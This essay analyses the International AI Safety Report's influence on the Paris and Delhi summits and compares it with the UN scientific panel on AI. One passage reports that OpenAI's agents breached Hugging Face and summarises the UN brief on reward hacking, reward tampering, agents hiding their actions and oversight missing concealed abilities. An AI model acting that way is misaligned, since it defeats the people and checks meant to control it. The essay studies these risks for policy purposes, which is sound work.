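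The summit's investment announcements were much more successful. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund. Bengio said that world leaders needed to take AI's risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, told Axios that the right conversations were taking place even if the official results didn't show it.

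Paris is the best example for the view that a report without recommendations is easy to ignore, but governments there would probably have ignored recommendations from a panel of scientists too. They ignored a fairly specific plan, with a date, that their own ministers had written in Seoul nine months earlier.

The companies did somewhat better. In Seoul, they had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Wildeford praised new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, though the French company Mistral had not published the one it promised. Because these promises named the companies responsible, outsiders could easily check who had kept them. This suggests that naming who is responsible for a promise may matter more than whether scientists recommended it.

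### Delhi

Before the Delhi summit, the project predicted on PR Newswire that the 2026 findings would "inform discussions" there, and the British minister wrote in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report. Bengio told Transformer that he didn't expect treaties but thought such events help countries coordinate informally.

*88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the summit's declaration, which covers access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. In the passage on security, the countries call a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important and recognise voluntary industry-led measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

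Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. He praised its practical approaches to reducing "high-impact failures", including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, which tie specific precautions to specific signs of danger. The declaration that his ministry announced less than three weeks later contains none of these approaches. Critics of the report's neutrality could cite this as a clear case of praise without action. But India wanted as many countries as possible to endorse the declaration, and Vaishnaw had told reporters that he hoped for more than 80, so thresholds for dangerous AI may never have had much chance of being included.

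Initially, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The United States, China and the UK all endorsed it. The American endorsement was surprising because Kratsios had rejected global governance the day before the declaration appeared.

The United States had declined to endorse Bengio's 2026 edition that same month, but it accepted the declaration, so a general dislike of international AI texts can't be the whole explanation. The declaration was non-binding, praised AI adoption and never mentioned risk, while the report recommended no policy but described in detail how American companies' models might help people make weapons. The report's subject may therefore have mattered more to the Americans than its neutrality. But Washington also had good reasons to be polite to its host, India,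 which joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, during the summit, and that may be why it accepted the declaration.

As in Paris, India's summit did more for investment than for safety. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that India expected over $200 billion of AI and deep-tech investment within two years. It quoted Bengio on the danger of depending on untrustworthy foreign suppliers but did not mention his report. Leading AI companies also made two voluntary commitments, neither of which concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages.

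Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". Russell had called the Paris declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". He was more positive this time: he thought any commitments were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

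The summit hosts' changing priorities had little visible effect on the report. Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks while India widened the summit's agenda, and India's priorities appear mainly in the minister's foreword. Bengio's control over the text helps explain this, since neither France nor India could require a chapter on access to computing power. But no government had approved the findings, so governments could easily leave them out of a declaration.

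Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned after Paris against combining extreme risks, faster AI development and inclusion in one summit again. He expected confusion and "watered down outputs", and wanted a separate process for safety and security. Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into one track for frontier AI and another for its public benefits. The Delhi declaration makes both proposals look fairly sensible, although a separate safety meeting would presumably attract far fewer than 88 participants.

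### Use outside the summits

Citations are weak evidence of the report's influence, because a government can cite it without changing any policy or change policy because of it without citing it. The best evidence would be a government document that gives one of the report's findings as the reason for a decision the government was not already planning to make. Even then, the government might have learned of the finding elsewhere, because the report contains no new research. A British official worried about AI being used to make biological weapons could have learned of the risk from the report, from the AI Security Institute or directly from the companies.

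Most of the examples on record are closer to citation or publicity than to use in policy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, for example, has a web page that explains the 2025 edition in plain language but doesn't connect the findings to any Australian policy. The page is useful publicity, which the UK had asked panel members to provide.

India went further in words, with Vaishnaw writing in his foreword that the 2026 edition was meant to help policymakers and others "shape national strategies". This only states the report's purpose, and the Delhi declaration is a poor indicator of how far India's government has used the report that way.

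Chinese and EU policies' influence on the report is easier to document than the report's influence on them, because the report describes those policies. Campos and Touzet praised early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI for their approach to managing frontier risks, but did not credit the report for it. The code and the report cover similar risks and can draw on the same research, so a resemblance between them would be weak evidence that either had influenced the other.

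The report's influence is hardest to judge in the UK, because the government was already worried about loss of control. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who co-signed the 2025 foreword, said losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The report may have strengthened Kyle's view, but his predecessors had put loss of control on the Bletchley agenda before Bengio began writing the report.

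The report's most plausible route into policy is through its panel, many of whose members are officials who see drafts before publication. One of them could have used the section on cyberattacks to brief a minister, or persuaded a colleague to fund better tests of AI models. Governments rarely publish that kind of advice, so the report could have had more influence than the summit declarations show.

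## The UN scientific panel as a comparison with a broader scope

Every edition of the International AI Safety Report has covered only general-purpose AI and its risks, so the series can't show how a wider remit would have affected its catastrophic-risk content. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI allows a rough comparison. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its mandate covers AI's opportunities and risks in every field except the military.

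### The prediction of 2024

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues expected a broad UN process to "struggle to give adequate focus" to the risks of advanced AI. They thought it would be too slow, too easy to politicize and too broad for such demanding science. That was the main reason they proposed two reports, a broad one from the UN and a narrow one from another body.

They still wanted governments closely involved in the UN's report, and advised against a UN process run by scientists alone. Such a process could "potentially dilute the content on AI risks", they wrote, and would lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN would have to spread its resources over many subjects, and it had no secretariat with the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute.

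The General Assembly then created something close to the version they had warned about. Scientists write the UN panel's reports, and no government approves them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this was contentious because developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a channel for giving the panel administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

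The richer countries mostly won, which makes the UN panel a better test of how scope affects content than the IPCC would be. If catastrophic-risk content shrank at the IPCC, the cause could be either the broad agenda or the governments' line-by-line approval. Governments have no such power at the UN panel, which, like Bengio's report, must also avoid prescribing policy.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
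|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose AI, risks only | All non-military AI, opportunities and risks |
| Appointment | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all members for three years |
| Final say | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Speed | Six months for the interim report, then roughly yearly editions and two short updates | Three months for the preliminary report, then yearly reports and occasional briefs |
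| Membership | Over 100 contributors in 2026, with advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | 40 experts from 37 countries |
| Catastrophic risk | Three sections, 22 pages in 2026 | Scattered passages and a box in July 2026, and a brief on loss of control in September |

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The UN process was fairly quick, at least this time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting. During that time, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

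The findings fall into seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. Only the fourth is mainly about security, and its three pages also cover energy use and electronic waste.

By a rough count, about a tenth of the report's main text (about 1,300 words, excluding the executive summary) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. That is close to the share in the interim report of May 2024 and well below the 17% in the February 2026 edition, whose three sections on these subjects total about 9,000 words.

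Cyberattacks take up more than half of those 1,300 words, mostly in a box that gives specific examples of the hacking abilities of new models. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. With help from AI, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

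Several chapters discuss loss of control briefly. It is the first of nine points about AI agents, where the members warn that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that existing oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. It appears later in a list of alignment risks, alongside bias and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users. The members did not assess whether current systems could cause a loss of control, whereas that assessment was the main finding on the subject in every edition of Bengio's report.

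The panel's coverage is weakest on biological and chemical weapons. In the main passage, one item in a list of evidence gaps, the panel claims that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered pathogens. It cites none of these studies and adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The International AI Safety Report had needed seven pages to explain why experiments on that question disagreed. The panel's mandate also limited its coverage, because the members concluded that chemical and biological misuse falls outside their remit wherever it concerns the military.

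The UN panel's version is therefore shorter and less precise, but still prominent. The executive summary of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a paragraph warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel's central warning on its web page for the report is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities.

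Some of the wording is also stronger than a large committee might be expected to produce, so consensus evidently didn't make everything vague. The chapter on agents ends with a call for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting so that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This is close to a policy recommendation, and it got through a panel with members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The members serve as individuals, though, and the disclaimer doesn't commit any of them to every sentence.

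The coverage is thin at least partly because the report is short. Its main text has 36 pages for everything from crop forecasts to deepfakes, so nearly every subject got only a few paragraphs. The 2027 report will be a fairer test of the broad mandate's effect, because the members will have had a year to write it.

The scope was also narrower in practice than on paper. The members described general-purpose AI as "the main topic of this report" and discussed narrow AI mostly in the chapter on health, education and farming. So the comparison is better evidence about adding benefits and social harms to the agenda than about adding narrow AI.

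### The September brief on loss of control

The preliminary report named AI and the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects for thematic briefs, which are short publications between annual reports. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) still listed the same three subjects in August. The first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control.

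The reason was the summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had acted without anyone directing the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains how training can produce such behaviour. An agent may learn to game its objectives (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable agents can find more loopholes and hide their actions better.

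The members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen later, and argued that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones. They also reviewed safety practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any.

The September brief is a much fuller treatment than the one in July, and it came from a body with a broad mandate. The UN panel could publish it then because it has the power to issue briefs. With only an annual report, it would have had to wait until May 2027. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested that the UN's experts release occasional reports on timely subjects, first as preliminary drafts, and the September brief is labelled an "advance unedited version". However, the Council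 on Foreign Relations points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

Some critics thought the brief gave loss of control too much weight. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. The researchers argue that describing the agents as the cause of a failure moves the blame from the company to the model. They also object to the suggestion that the agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, because it attributes human motives to software. They would have put corporate liability first, since it already justifies action and doesn't depend on a contested story about catastrophe.

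Part of this criticism is about emphasis. In their press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the members called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" and described agents with goals of their own as the graver concern. The brief also covers liability, though the passage that Tucker and colleagues quote is mainly about how hard it would be to apply. A reader who thinks ordinary negligence explains the incident will disagree with this emphasis. But the complaint is that the panel gave catastrophic risk too much attention, when it was expected to have trouble giving it enough.

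### How far the comparison can be trusted

Bengio's presence at both bodies is the most obvious problem with the comparison. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that, when the preliminary report came out, he warned that science could not guarantee AI would not cause "catastrophic harm". Ressa's statement was more about AI failing to deliver its promised gains. Bengio doesn't have the final say at the UN, so he had to win other members' agreement. But the General Assembly left the panel's working methods to its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, which gives him a good deal of influence over what the panel does next.

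Outsiders can't easily tell how he uses it. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the members had not made clear how they secure and demonstrate their independence. A public account of how the members chose the subject of the first brief would help answer that complaint.

The UN panel also had Bengio's report to draw on. Its preliminary report cites the February 2026 edition at least seven times, including on the evidence dilemma and alignment. Pouget and colleagues had hoped that a good narrow report would be very influential at the UN, though they also warned that relying on it too heavily could make some governments feel excluded. With three months to cover seven domains, the UN's scientists might have written much less about loss of control if they had started from nothing,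 so Bengio's report may be part of the reason the UN report still covers the subject.

The incident would have pushed loss of control up the agenda of almost any body that studies AI. It can explain the September brief but probably not the July report, which doesn't mention it. The July report is therefore better evidence, because the incident is less likely to have influenced it, but it is also the weaker case for a broad scope.

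Even in July, coverage seems to have followed events. Cyberattacks got a long box three months after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Biological weapons, which had no comparable event, got the least coverage. A broad panel may cover catastrophic risks well once something has gone wrong. That would help little with a risk whose first serious event could be a pandemic.

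Government preferences, however, had little visible effect on the preliminary report. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations for the UN's July meeting on AI governance, while most other groups put safety first. The same article summarises a later discussion in which participants credited the preliminary report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Governments with a veto might have prevented that. This suggests that independence from governments protects catastrophic-risk content more than a narrow scope does, although one three-month report is weak evidence for it.

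### Is the narrow report still needed?

The best argument for relying on the UN panel alone is its standing. The Council on Foreign Relations' article claims that no equivalent institution combines the panel's scope, representation and gravitas. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he knows what those governments want from such a body but may also be partial to it. The panel has members from eight African countries, while only three African governments nominated advisers to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. According to Euronews (2026), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

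Pouget and colleagues, who designed the two-report plan, conceded that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led report would probably be the most viable. The two bodies also compete for the same experts, including their chair. The UN panel assessed the summer's incident within months, while Bengio's series has published nothing since February.

The Manushya Foundation, a civil-society group, argues that the UN panel duplicates the work of UNESCO and the ITU. That may be true of education or connectivity, but the argument is less convincing for weapons and loss of control, which neither agency usually works on.

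The main reason to keep the narrow report is its depth. A government that wants to know how much AI helps a novice make a pathogen will learn very little from the UN's July report. The February edition describes the experiments, explains why their results conflict and discusses the safeguards. The case is now weaker for loss of control, because the September brief covers the subject seriously and uses newer evidence.

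The narrow report also seems to have influenced laws. At the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants noted that its three categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appear in Chinese AI law. According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 also draw partly on the report. The participants were anonymous and the summary gives no details, but these examples are more concrete than anything in the summit declarations.

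Ending the narrow report would also remove one of the UN panel's main sources. If either the report or the panel stopped, the other would have to change. Bengio dropped privacy and the environment in 2026 partly because the UN would cover them, and the panel's members could keep their passages on alignment short partly because his report already existed.

Pouget and colleagues wanted a firmer arrangement, in which the UN would formally request the narrow report every year. They found problems with all three permanent hosts they considered. The network of national AI safety institutes had few members, many countries saw the OECD as a club of rich nations, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, depended on funding for individual projects. For now, Bengio is the most visible link between the two reports, and that link will last only as long as he holds both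 posts.
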